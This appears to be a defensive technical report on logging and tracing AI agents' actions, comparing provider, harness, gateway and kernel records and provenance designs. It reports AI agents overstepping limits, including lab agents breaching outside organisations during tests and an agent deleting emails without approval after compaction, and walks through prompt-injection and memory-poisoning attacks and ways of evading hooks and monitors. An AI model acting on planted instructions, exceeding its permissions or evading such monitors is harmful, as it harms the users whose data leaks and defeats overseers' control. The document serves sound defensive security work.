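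Someone else then attacked the real project. Bargury (2026) reconstructed the events in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* using GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. On 28 January, an account named "glthub-actions", one letter different from GitHub's own automation account, copied the project. Twelve minutes later, it opened an issue containing planted instructions. About five minutes after that, it closed the issue and changed the title to "user error".

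The consequences became visible on 17 February, when someone used a stolen publishing key to release a tampered version of Cline that silently installed another program on users' computers. It was withdrawn after about eight hours, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*. Bargury published his timeline two days after the release.

An unexpected software release is a conventional event, and people noticed it within hours. By then, the planted issue had been public for 20 days. Khan says the vulnerability ended on 9 February, but the stolen key still worked eight days later. A record showing the issue's title beside the commands the agent ran could have exposed the attack on 28 January, before the attacker published anything. With that record, the maintainers would also have known which keys to replace.

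Conventional monitoring had more evidence of this attack than of the one in the mail example. The planted text started the attack, but the attacker then needed excessive permissions and a stolen key, and both leave traces that security teams already look for. A rule that flagged account names resembling GitHub's own might have caught the first step, and a check for releases made outside the usual process could have caught the last.

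Bargury could recover the original issue only because an independent archive had stored it before the attacker changed the title. Few companies have an outside archive of the emails and documents their agents read. If an agent's log contains only a link to a source, an attacker who can edit the source can remove the evidence after the agent reads it.

### Intrusions by laboratories' own agents

In 2026, agents run by AI laboratories broke into outside organisations' systems during the laboratories' tests. No outsider had planted text to mislead the agents, so these were not persuasion attacks, and they are useful here only for comparing when the victim and the operator noticed the break-ins.

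Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Some of the tests were therefore at least three months old when the public learned of them, although Anthropic may have noticed the breaches earlier.

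The timing is clearer for the intrusion into Hugging Face, which ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026).

The victim's monitoring worked here. Hugging Face had to detect activity on its own systems that no authorised user should have caused, which is what conventional security tools were built to do.

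OpenAI had detailed records of its agents' work, which the research organisation METR later used to study their behaviour. But Hugging Face could describe only the activity on its servers, so OpenAI had to work out which of its many agent runs had caused that activity. If each run had attached an identifier to its outgoing requests, Hugging Face could have found the identifier in its logs and given it to OpenAI.

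## Choosing where to record what an agent does

In the Hugging Face intrusion, the victim and the operator held different records of the same activity. A company that deploys an agent can often choose among four places to record its activity: the model provider's servers, the harness, a gateway on the path to the tools, and the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and programs depend on it to start other programs, open files and use the network.

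| Capture point | What it can record | What it misses | Who could falsify the record | Cost to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The full context of each model call and the reply, including requested tool calls | Whether the harness ran a call, and what the call did | The provider, or anyone who controls the harness and so chooses what to send | Little engineering, but the provider decides what customers can export |
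| Harness | The user's request, the context, and each tool's name, arguments and result | What a program does after a tool call starts it | Anyone who can edit the harness's code, settings or log files, sometimes including the agent | Work on each agent, repeated when its framework changes |
| Gateway | The name, arguments and result of each tool call that passes through it | Shell commands, local files, direct connections and usually the user's request | The gateway's administrators | A server to run, a new tool address in each agent, and network rules to stop detours |
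| Kernel | Programs started, files opened and connections made | Prompts, tool names, and the content of encrypted traffic | Anyone with administrator control of the machine | Privileged software on each machine, usually running Linux |

### The model provider

The provider receives the whole context of every model call. In the mail example, its copy would include the attacker's email and the assistant's request to send the bank-details sheet, so an investigator could read both in one place.

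However, a record of a request doesn't show whether the action happened. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) points out that a harness may never run a command the model requested, and may return only part of the terminal output to the model. Its software therefore keeps a second record of the harness's own function calls and joins the two records using run identifiers. The provider can often infer the outcome from the next model call, which normally contains the tool's result. But if the run ends after the request, or the harness shortens the result, the provider can't be sure of the outcome from its copy.

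### The harness

Of the four places, only the harness handles the user's request, the context, the tool call and its result together. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for controlling agents, adds stored memory and any reasoning that the framework exposes.

Developers can collect these records after a run or during it. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) does both. For Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, it gathers the session files the agents leave behind. For agents built with OpenAI's and Google's software development kits, it wraps each tool in code that writes a record whenever the agent calls the tool. Recording during the run is safer because an attacker could alter or delete a session file before anyone collects it.

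Some harnesses also offer hooks, which are scripts that run at fixed moments. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can run a hook when a session starts, when the user submits a prompt, and before and after a tool call. It passes the details to a script or web address, so a company can send each event off the computer as it happens. *GENESIS* (2026), a system in which agents build and test mobile-network software, uses five of the 29 such events it counts in Claude Code. It also notes that the events and the rules for blocking an action differ between harnesses, so a company with several coding agents will probably need separate hooks for each.

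Hooks can miss what an agent does, so they are weaker evidence for security work than *GENESIS* suggests. The paper calls them an objective witness because they run outside the model's control. Anthropic lets people define hooks in user, project or company-managed settings files, and an agent that can edit the user's files might be able to remove a hook from the user or project settings. Company-managed settings should be safer, as long as the agent has no administrator rights. Hooks also follow tool calls, so an agent can use one call to start a script that does hundreds of things without triggering another hook.

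### A gateway in front of the tools

A tool gateway is a server that receives an agent's tool calls and forwards them to the tools, whereas the model gateway in the mail example handles traffic to the model provider. Errico considers a tool gateway easy to add because the only change to the agent is the tool's address. The tool gateway receives structured requests, so in the mail example it could record the search terms, file name and recipient. It would have the manager's original request only if the harness passed it along, which Errico recommends doing at the start of each session.

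Agents can often act without going through the gateway. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths an agent's action can take, including shell commands, direct network connections and background processes. An ordinary gateway can check only one of them, the tool calls sent to it over the web. Routing tools on the same machine through the gateway lets it check three. A harness's own permission system can check five, and adding an ordinary gateway to it gives more detail about some calls but covers no new paths. A kernel monitor could in principle check 13.

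These counts come mostly from analysis, since the tests covered only four of the 15 paths. They don't measure how often agents use each path. An office assistant that can act only through approved web tools may send everything through the one path that a gateway covers, whereas a coding agent with a shell can easily bypass the gateway. Blocking the agent's other outgoing connections helps, because a direct connection then fails instead of going unrecorded.

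### The kernel

Most kernel monitors for agents use eBPF, which runs small programs inside the Linux kernel without changing the kernel's code. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) explains how it works. A developer attaches an eBPF program to an event, such as a file opening or another program starting, and the kernel runs it each time the event occurs. To prevent crashes and hangs, the kernel refuses to load any eBPF program that might access memory unsafely or loop forever. The eBPF program sends the data it collects to ordinary software for storage and analysis.

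An agent with ordinary user rights cannot switch such a monitor off. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the kernel, the checking step, and the privileged software that loads its monitor can be trusted. An agent with administrator rights could undermine all three, so a company should not give an agent those rights on a machine where the company relies on kernel records.

Coverage depends on which events a product attaches to. Toyoda and colleagues tested a kernel tool called ActPlane on 15 sample actions. It checked seven and missed seven tool calls and one direct network message. It also failed to load on two other versions of Linux they tried, so it may be harder to deploy than readers would expect of a kernel tool. Kernel records are also noisy because they include programs unrelated to the agent.

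### The gap between intent and action

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that sets out to tidy some code, reads a hostile web page and inserts a backdoor instead. A trace from the harness might show that a tool named "execute script" succeeded, and a system monitor might show a command shell writing to a file. Both records would be accurate, but neither would show that the agent had abandoned its task.

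The two kinds of record also differ in volume. In Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*, the security vendor Sysdig claims that the kernel records about seven processes for every action an agent logs. The figure comes from a product announcement that does not describe the agents, the tasks or the method of counting. The ratio must vary widely with the task, since compiling a program starts many processes and reading a calendar through a web service may start none.

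Sysdig's chief technology officer argues that an agent's own account of its actions is useful context but not evidence, and that a mismatch between that account and the system's records counts as a detection. Comparing the two would catch a tampered log or a script that did more than its name suggested. It would miss the mail example, because the harness would accurately log that the assistant sent the sheet.

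Cui and colleagues tested what an application trace can miss. Their agent ran a script that wrote a file and renamed it, and a program on the same machine that the agent had not started later read the file. The tracing software Langfuse recorded the agent's own steps but not the later read. Agent-Warden linked the read to the agent because it marks each file that the agent's processes write and passes the mark to any process that reads it. It reproduced the full chain in all 30 runs of each of its two versions on two types of machine, and slowed a separate test workload by 0.2% to 3.5%.

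The researchers designed the script to produce this chain and added tracing only to the agent, so the result shows where a typical trace stops but not how often that matters. Agent-Warden also misses some ways of reading and writing files, including files that a program maps into its memory, and loses its marks when the machine restarts.

For an agent that acts only through web services, kernel records add much less. In the mail example, a kernel monitor on the vendor's server would show the assistant's process connecting to the mail service. Reading 14 emails and sending one would probably look like the same encrypted connection.

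### AgentSight

AgentSight records model traffic and system activity on one machine and then joins the two records, without requiring changes to the agent.

1. It attaches eBPF programs to the functions in the encryption library that the agent uses to communicate. These copy each prompt before encryption and each response after decryption.
2. It attaches others to kernel events such as program starts, file opens and connections. A filter keeps events from the agent's process and the processes descended from it, and discards the rest.
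3. Separate software matches actions to model responses using three signals: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the response, and whether it used a file name, web address or command that appeared in the response.
4. It sends the joined record to a second model with instructions to act as a security analyst. That model returns a written judgement and a confidence score.

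The copied prompts matter most for persuasion-based attacks, because they should include the hostile text that the agent read.

Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three programming tasks, three times each with AgentSight and three times without. AgentSight slowed the tasks by an average of 2.9%. To test detection, they asked an agent to download and build a project whose instructions led to a web page containing a hidden prompt. The prompt told the agent to read a system file of user accounts and send it to an outside server, as though this were part of the build. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged the actions, with high confidence, as not fitting the task.

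That is one attack, and its result was obviously suspicious. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary work, where an agent may have good reasons to read system files and contact new servers. The second model also reads the attacker's text, so an attacker could try to manipulate it too, which the tests did not cover.

### AgentLoupe

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that AgentSight's matching fails under realistic attacks, because an agent's action can take effect much later and through an unrelated process. In its example, an attacker gets an agent to write a script and schedule it to run every hour. An hour later, the system's scheduler runs the script, which connects to the attacker and lets him type commands on the machine. AgentSight's filter would discard the scheduler's activity because the scheduler does not descend from the agent, and the delay is also far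 longer than AgentSight's half-second matching window.

AgentLoupe avoids matching by time. It attaches an identifier to each exchange with the model and has the kernel carry that identifier forward.

1. When it recognises a new prompt in the decrypted traffic, it assigns a new number to the part of the agent that sent the prompt.
2. Any process that the agent starts inherits the number.
3. When a numbered process writes a file, the file receives the number. A process that later opens or runs the file takes the number from it. Network connections can carry numbers in a similar way.
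4. A new user prompt gets a fresh number. If the agent has already read a file with an older number, AgentLoupe records a link between the two instead of merging them.
5. Software outside the kernel groups the records by number and sends each group, with any linked groups, to a second model for a risk assessment.

In the scheduler attack, AgentLoupe linked the later network connection to the model exchange that had produced the script. In a second test, one session planted an instruction in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that coding agents read. A later session followed that instruction and ran an unwanted command in response to an ordinary request. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. The second model gave both attacks the same high threat level, with confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.90.

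Bao and colleagues did not run AgentSight against either attack. They inferred from its published design that it would fail, and their reasoning is sound for the later connection. But the agent's own processes wrote the script and the scheduler entry, so AgentSight would probably have recorded both when they were written. A rule that flagged new scheduled jobs could then have raised an alert an hour before the attacker connected. With AgentSight, however, an investigator could not trace the connection back to the prompt.

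They did run both tools to measure overhead, using Claude Code on three tasks with five runs of each.

| Task | AgentSight, tested by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, tested by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

Small differences here mean little, because the model's response time varies from run to run. With its identifiers switched off, AgentLoupe appeared to make compiling 0.1% faster. The slowdown from carrying identifiers is clearest in compiling, where they raised the overhead from about zero to 7.7%, although this was less than two seconds.

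Neither tool has a measured error rate. If AgentLoupe passes numbers too freely, a widely shared file could connect one prompt to much of the machine's later activity. If it passes them too cautiously, it will miss real links. Bao and colleagues acknowledge both risks and say that measuring them requires tests with known chains of cause and effect.

### When the agent runs in the provider's cloud

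Customers of a hosted assistant, such as the users exposed to ShadowLeak, do not control its code, the machine it runs on, or its route to the tools. They can use three kinds of evidence.

- **The provider's audit log.** Microsoft's Copilot log is an example, subject to the gaps described in the previous section.
- **The provider's own detection.** Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a service that examines the processes, scripts and libraries of agents hosted on Google's platform. It also looks for attempts to steal data, repeated permission denials and suspicious creation of access tokens. Customers receive the findings in Google's security console.
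- **The customer's own systems.** The mail and document logs still show what the assistant did to the company's data, and they do not depend on the assistant's vendor.

Errico proposes a stronger arrangement, in which the vendor sends each tool call to a policy service the customer chooses and waits for a decision before running it. The vendor would supply at least the tool, operation, arguments, user and session identifier, and would let the customer export a record of every action. This is a specification for vendors to adopt, so customers cannot assume that a product offers it. The customer would also have to trust the vendor to send every action to the policy service.

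### A choice for each type of agent

For a hosted assistant, the vendor's records are the main source, so a company should examine them before buying. The export should list the emails and files the assistant read and each tool call with its arguments, all under one session identifier. The company can check this with a sample run in a test account. It can then compare the export with its own mail and document logs. A sent message with no matching tool call deserves investigation. If the assistant uses tools that the company hosts, a gateway in front of them provides a record that the vendor does not control.

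For a coding agent on a laptop, hooks in company-managed settings are the best starting point, provided they send each event to a server straight away. A tool gateway would miss most of what the agent does, because coding agents rely heavily on files and shell commands.

AgentSight can trace agents from the kernel on Linux, but few companies can use it this way on every laptop. Its eBPF capture needs Linux and administrator rights, according to eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*, the documentation for the current software. On macOS and Windows, AgentSight reads the session files that the agent itself writes, so it provides no independent check. It cannot use eBPF to trace Cursor, a popular code editor with a built-in agent. By default, it saves recordings in the folder where the user starts it, which may be the agent's working folder. A company should promptly move them elsewhere to protect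 them from the agent and because they can contain prompts and responses.

EDR can supply the system-side records on laptops that already run it. Sophos, a security company, studied alerts that AI agents triggered in its Windows product and found that some of the agents' activity looks like ordinary use and some looks like an intruder's. Hook records can help an analyst sort these alerts because they show the user's request and the command the agent chose. The analyst will usually have to match the hook records to EDR entries by time and command text.

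When a company runs **a custom agent in its own cloud**, it controls all the capture points except a model provider's servers. It should record the full context and every tool call in the harness, then make the gateway the agent's only route out. A kernel monitor is worth adding if the agent can run code or shell commands. If the agent only calls web services, the harness and gateway records will usually be more useful than a kernel monitor's.

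The records also need a common identifier. In tests by Toyoda and colleagues, the tool call carried an identifier that the gateway copied into its own record, which made invented identifiers detectable. Kernel events have no such field, but running each task in its own container, an isolated environment with its own processes, would let an investigator trace the programs that start inside it to a single run.

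## Recording what the agent read and where it came from

In the mail example, one of the 14 emails the assistant read on Friday caused the leak. An investigator would need to know that this email entered the context, which tool call fetched it and who sent it. The harness can record all of this because it adds every segment to the context.

### One record for each segment

Seven fields are enough to describe a segment when it arrives. The table shows them for two segments of the mail example, with invented values.

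| Field | What it holds | Attacker's email | Bank-details sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A number used for this segment only | seg-11 | seg-19 |
| Source | Where the text came from | Manager's inbox, from the supplier's mailbox | Shared documents, finance folder |
| Producing tool call | The call that returned the text | call-1, mail search | call-3, file open |
| Content hash | A short fingerprint computed from the exact text | 9f2c… | 41be… |
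| Trust label | How far the source may direct the agent | Outside: may inform, may not instruct | Internal: may inform, may not instruct |
| Sensitivity label | How much harm disclosure would do | Ordinary | Restricted |
| Time | When the segment entered the context | Friday, 10:02:07 | Friday, 10:02:31 |

The manager's request and the developer's standing instructions would each have their own record, with no tool call listed as the source and a trust label showing that the agent may follow the instructions.

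A content hash changes if a single character of the text changes, so an investigator can use it to check whether the email now in the mailbox is the one the assistant read. The hash cannot recover the original text if someone has since edited it, as the attacker on Cline did with the title of the planted issue, so the harness should also keep a copy of the text and put a pointer to it in the record.

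The harness should choose the trust label based on the source, not the wording, which the attacker controls. A familiar sender does not justify a higher label either. The supplier is a real business partner, but nobody at the company authorised it to instruct the assistant. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) similarly ties each label to particular uses. In its example, a calendar can establish that an hour is free, but not that the user wants to book it.

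Segment size also matters. If the harness treated the whole mail search result as one segment, its record would point to 14 emails instead of one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists choosing which parts of the context to label separately as an open challenge. One segment per email is a sensible minimum, but an email can also quote an earlier message from a colleague, which should have a different label.

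### How text loses its source

A record of where text came from, made when the text arrives, becomes less useful once the agent rewrites the text. Suppose the assistant keeps notes between sessions, and on Friday it saves one that reads "Supplier reports need a copy of the bank-details sheet sent for verification", followed by the attacker's address. A month later the manager asks for another report, and the assistant recalls the note. The new session's records would list only a note from the assistant's own memory, not the outside email, so the attacker's instruction would look like the manager's standing preference.

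Zhan and colleagues call this failure authority collapse. To measure it, they wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories. In each pair, the user stated a claim in one history, and in the other the same claim came from a source the user had not endorsed, such as a tool result. They then had seven models condense the histories into stored notes, using seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from existing memory products. In 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, some unendorsed claims became notes that implied more authority than their source had. The remaining combination stored none of those claims.

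On average, 17.8% of the unendorsed claims gained authority in this way. The rate was low mainly because the models left 74.0% of the claims out of their notes. Requiring the models to keep the claim raised the rate under one plain set of instructions from 21.6% to 55.8%.

They also tested what agents did with such notes. Agents given a note without its source carried out the unauthorised action in 50.3% of cases and the matching authorised action in 49.4%, so they could not tell the two apart. Naming the source in the text of the note reduced the unauthorised rate only to 40.5%. A separate label stating the note's authority reduced it to 5.8%, while agents still completed 53.9% of the authorised tasks. The label needs its own field in the memory store because models too easily disregard a phrase inside the note.

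Rewriting can also remove text that the agent should have kept. When a conversation nears the model's length limit, many harnesses replace the older turns with a summary, which is called compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user agreed. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left out the user's condition. In a broader set of tests, summaries kept an average of 17% of such conditions. A separate step that extracted the conditions and added them after the summary kept more than 90%.

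These sessions involved no attacker, but the same loss would matter in an investigation. If the manager had told her assistant never to send attachments without asking, investigators would need to know whether that rule was still in the context when the assistant sent the sheet.

### Eight transfers to record

Shah and Kathrotia of Google propose in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) that the harness write a record every time it moves information. They divide an agent's state into four stores: the working context, the full transcript of the run, long-term memory, and the environment, meaning the files, websites and other systems the agent acts on. They identify eight kinds of transfer between stores or between agents.

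| Transfer | What the harness does | What to record | Does the check need a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Adds a tool result or screenshot to the context | Source, labels, hash, producing tool call | No |
| Context assembly | Loads rule files, tool descriptions and recalled memories | Their hashes, and the decision to admit each memory | No |
| Compaction | Replaces older turns with a summary | Identifiers and user conditions kept or dropped, and a pointer to the full transcript | Only for the conditions |
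| Memory write | Saves text for later sessions | Source segments, labels, writer | Only to assign an authority label |
| Consolidation | Merges or updates memories | Source segments, authority label, entries replaced | Only to assign an authority label |
| Action | Runs a tool call that changes something | Tool, arguments, input segments, approval | No, unless the harness predicts the outcome first |
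| Rollback | Returns to an earlier state | Identifiers of the saved states and of the model server's cache | No |
| Delegation | Gives a sub-agent a task | Task, labels and permissions passed on, and the result | No |

A transfer can fail in three ways. It can admit unchecked content, as when an email search returns the attacker's message. It can lose part of the content while rewriting it, as happened to the user's condition in the inbox tests. It can also restore an earlier state incompletely.

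The third failure involves a cache that users never see. The server that runs the model often stores earlier computation to avoid processing the same text twice. If the harness undoes a step but the server keeps that cache, the discarded text can still influence the model. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which this changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the discarded text was no longer in the request. Customers of a commercial model may be unable to see the cache, in which case the harness can only record that the cache wasn't visible and resend the whole prompt in a way that avoids reusing it.

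All eight transfers use the same record format, which has six groups of fields:

1. the type of transfer, the step, the session, the time and a hash of the previous record, which helps to reveal tampering;
2. the component that acted, the person or organisation responsible, and any approval in force, with a count of how often the agent has used it;
3. the identifier, hash and labels of every input segment;
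4. the same details for every output segment, with pointers to the full text;
5. the checks the harness ran, their results and the user's conditions at that point;
6. for actions and rollbacks, the identifiers of the saved states and of the server's cache.

Listing inputs and outputs together lets an investigator follow text through several rewrites. In the version of the mail example with a saved note, the memory-write record would list seg-11 as an input and the note as an output. A month later, the context-assembly record would list the note as an input. An investigator could then trace the second leak back to the attacker's email, if the company had kept Friday's transcript. Shah and Kathrotia therefore advise keeping the source text for as long as the memory exists.

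*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in agents, separates an agent's memory into raw observations, facts extracted from them, memories the agent inferred, and memories it later revised. An investigator would treat a sentence copied from a supplier's email differently from a preference the model inferred about the manager.

### Which checks need a model

Ordinary code can do most of the checks. It can compare the hash of a rule file with that of the approved version, search a summary for the account numbers and file names in the original, or confirm that a sub-agent has no permissions that its parent lacks.

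This kind of comparison fails on paraphrases. "Wait for my approval before deleting" and "deletions need sign-off" share almost no words, so only a model can judge whether a summary has kept the user's condition. This design also needs a model to choose a memory's authority label. An attacker can try to manipulate either judgment through the text the model reads, as with AgentSight's second model.

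Shah and Kathrotia reduce this risk by having the harness extract the user's conditions from the user's own messages before any outside text enters the context. After compaction, a model checks whether the summary still contains each condition, and a fixed rule rejects or repairs the summary if one is missing. An attacker could still try to convince the checking model that nothing is missing. The harness logs that model's prompt and answer, which would help someone discover the deception later but would not prevent it.

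The design also assumes that an attacker cannot alter the harness or the store that holds the records. Shah and Kathrotia leave two problems open: an attacker might steer the agent into a channel the harness does not log, or flood the harness with events.

### A five-step trace

Shah and Kathrotia illustrate the records with a hypothetical chain of failures across two sessions.

1. The agent reads a web page that contains a planted instruction.
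2. The page is long enough to trigger compaction, and the summary drops one of the user's conditions.
3. The agent saves content from the page to long-term memory.
4. In a later session, the harness loads that memory and the agent takes a prohibited action.
5. The harness restores the agent's files, but the model's server keeps the cache from the session.

An investigator would start from the record of the prohibited action, which lists the input segments, including one from memory. The memory-write record leads back to the web page, whose observation record has an untrusted label. The compaction record shows which condition disappeared, and the rollback record shows that the files were restored without a fresh cache. A log of tool calls might contain the page visit and the prohibited action, but they would be in different sessions with nothing to connect them.

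### The test on 240 runs

Shah and Kathrotia implemented all eight records in Python and tested them on 240 synthetic multi-step runs. Half were benign, and included approved privileged actions, summaries, memory merges, delegations and clean rollbacks. The other 120 each contained a deliberate fault from one of six families, with 20 runs in each family:

- a planted instruction with fake provenance;
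- a summary that dropped a user's condition;
- a memory that lost the limits of its source;
- reuse of an old approval after a rollback;
- a rollback that left the server's cache in place;
- a sub-agent that exceeded its permissions or mishandled untrusted data.

They compared their records with a log of tool calls and with spans in the style of OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for tracing software. Recall is the share of faulty runs that the checks flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign runs they flagged.

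| Records available to the checks | Recall | False positives | Faulty runs traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checks without a model | 91.7% | 0.0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

The spans held no lasting record of approvals, so the checks flagged 42 benign runs in which the agent had permission for a privileged action. The false-alarm rate depends partly on the rule Shah and Kathrotia applied to the spans. A rule that ignored missing approvals would have raised fewer alarms and perhaps caught fewer faults.

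Checks that didn't use a model missed ten faulty runs. In each, a summary kept every identifier but lost a condition in paraphrasing. Adding the model caught eight more faults, a modest gain given that it is the most expensive part of the system and the easiest to attack.

The researchers then removed groups of fields to see how often they could still trace a fault to the right step. Without the input and output segments, the rate fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. It fell to 65.0% without the approval and cache fields, and to 83.3% without the record of what each summary had changed.

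In runs, those losses are 60, 40 and 18, which add up to the 118 that the full records had traced. This is what one would expect if each fault depended on a single group of fields. Three families of faults (planted instructions, memories and sub-agents) would need the segment fields, two would need the approval and cache fields, and the summary faults would need the record of changes. This is an inference, because the paper does not break the results down by family. If it is right, the ablation mostly confirms that the designers supplied a field for each fault they had planned.

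The same concern applies to the main result, because Shah and Kathrotia built both the faults and the records. The test is good evidence that a log cannot reveal a dropped condition or a stale cache if it has no field for either, but weak evidence of how well the records would work in a company. Even if a company's runs resembled those in the test, zero false alarms in 120 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, or up to about 300 false alarms a day for a company with 10,000 daily runs. Real office work would probably trigger false alarms more often, because it constantly mixes outside text with privileged actions. Shah and Kathrotia call for tests with live models and production systems.

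### When one label marks everything

To follow labels through a model call, the harness has to decide which labels the output inherits. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep state between requests, uses the standard rule: the output takes the highest sensitivity and the lowest trust of anything that went into it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that systems use such a rule because, when a model combines several sources, the only safe assumption at present is that the output carries all of their labels.

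In the mail example, this rule would correctly mark the email to the attacker as untrusted and restricted. But it would also mark the assistant's accurate summary and everything else the assistant wrote in that session. Compaction makes the problem last, because one untrusted email among a hundred turns is enough to mark the whole compacted summary.

Security researchers call this label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated it with groups of agents that pass each other results, without running a language model, and measured the share of tool calls that ended up with a high-sensitivity label. Labels spread less when agents could contact each other directly, because fewer intermediaries handled the data. They also spread less when only certain agents could use sensitive tools. No arrangement stopped the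 spread, and more direct connections gave defenders more channels to monitor. In the mail example, this suggests using one agent to read outside mail and another to open finance documents, so that fewer outputs carry both labels.

Zhan and colleagues found a similar drawback when they gave every memory the lowest label of any source in the conversation. Agents took the unauthorised action in only 5.1% of cases, but they also completed just 5.1% of the authorised tasks. Labelling each memory by its actual source blocked nearly as many unauthorised actions and left the authorised ones largely unaffected.

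Shah and Kathrotia suggest several ways to limit the spread. A harness can summarise trusted and untrusted turns separately, track the source of each claim, or replace old tool results with placeholders instead of summarising them. It can also keep untrusted text outside the context and give the model only a reference to it. This last method would not work for the manager's request, because the assistant has to read the emails to summarise them.

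Another approach is to estimate which inputs the model used. *Sightline* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) examined model calls in open-source programs and found that 12–14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. Its tool reads the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each new word draws on each earlier one. When set to miss about 1% of the inputs that mattered, the tool correctly dismissed 43.9–65.6% of those that did not. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels. If a commercial model's attention is not accessible, the tool can run the recorded text through an open model instead.

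The 1% figure is an average over calls that resemble the ones used for calibration. An attacker can write text that does not resemble them, and the input the tool wrongly dismisses could be the attacker's email. A company should therefore keep the full list of input segments and store an estimate like this one as an extra field.

An investigator can also look for an input's influence after the run. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for outside text, including paraphrases of it, in the arguments of a sensitive tool call. If it finds none, it replaces the suspect segment with neutral text and tests whether the agent would still make the call. In the mail example, an investigator could replace the attacker's email, run the assistant several times and see whether it still tried to send the sheet. This is possible only if the company has stored the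 full text of the context.

When the agent stores something, the tool also saves a record of where it came from, so it can trace text across sessions. On 400 scenarios, the tool scored 0.928 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, compared with 0.522 for a baseline that relies on labels and known tool paths. The researchers wrote the scenarios themselves, around the kinds of flow their tool was designed to find.

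### Text that imitates provenance

Labels also fail if the harness learns a segment's source from text the attacker can write. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, using recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public collection of attacks on agents. One of their rules flagged any bank transfer to a payee who had not appeared earlier in the account data. It caught 403 of 576 successful attacks, because the attacker's account number appeared only in the text of a message.

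The researchers then added one line to each flagged run, naming the attacker in the format of a directory entry. The rule then treated the attacker as a known payee in 94.0% of those runs, and the figure for a similar rule about email recipients was 99.0%. Mentioning the attacker in an ordinary sentence had no effect, because the rule accepted only text with the right structure.

Their fix was to accept a payee as known only if the name came back in answer to a lookup the agent had made. This reduced the evasion to zero, and the rules caught as many attacks and raised as many false alarms as before. On runs without the planted line, the weak and strong versions gave identical results, so a company that tests only on ordinary data could not tell which one it has.

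Matching results to lookups is not enough in the mail example, because the assistant did search the mailbox and the attacker's email was among the results. The company also has to decide which facts it trusts each tool to confirm. The staff directory can confirm that an address belongs to the finance team, but an email cannot, even if it contains a perfect copy of a directory entry. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who took over the directory would still defeat the check.

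### Screenshots

Some agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots. A screenshot may show the company's accounting program next to an advertisement that an attacker bought, but the harness receives it as one image with no text to label. Shah and Kathrotia propose recording a hash of the image and the regions that a screen-reading program detects. The record of each click should link to the screenshot the agent was looking at.

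That would help an investigator find what the agent clicked, but not who controlled that part of the screen. To determine that, the harness would have to match the position to the web page's structure or the operating system's list of windows. Otherwise it would have to treat the whole screen as untrusted, which brings back label creep. The harness also needs to keep the original images because it cannot capture a past screen again, even though it can often reopen a file.

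### The run as a graph

Linking input and output segments turns the records into a graph. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a standard form for these graphs, called Agent-BOM. The name comes from the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program.

The graph has one layer for the parts that exist before a run, such as the model, prompts, tools and long-term memory, and another for what happens during the run, including inputs, goals, reasoning, decisions and actions. Links between the layers show, for example, which action wrote to which memory. Nodes can carry attributes such as source, trust level and integrity status, much like the fields of a segment record.

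An audit rule for this graph has four parts: a suspicious starting point, a search backward for its origin, a search forward for its effects, and the conditions that make the path a violation. In one case study, an attacker supplied a fake maintenance rule containing a command to delete the agent's workspace, and the agent saved the rule to memory. In a later session, the agent recalled the rule and ran the command. The audit started at the deletion and traced it back to the stored memory, then to the outside input that the memory came from.

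In Agent-BOM, Li and colleagues define how to arrange and query the evidence, while Shah and Kathrotia's transfer records define when the harness must write it down. Agent-BOM's graph has no dedicated type of node or link for compaction, so an investigator might not find a condition that compaction dropped. Its nodes for the agent's reasoning and the basis of its decisions depend heavily on what the model writes about itself. Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write every record because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

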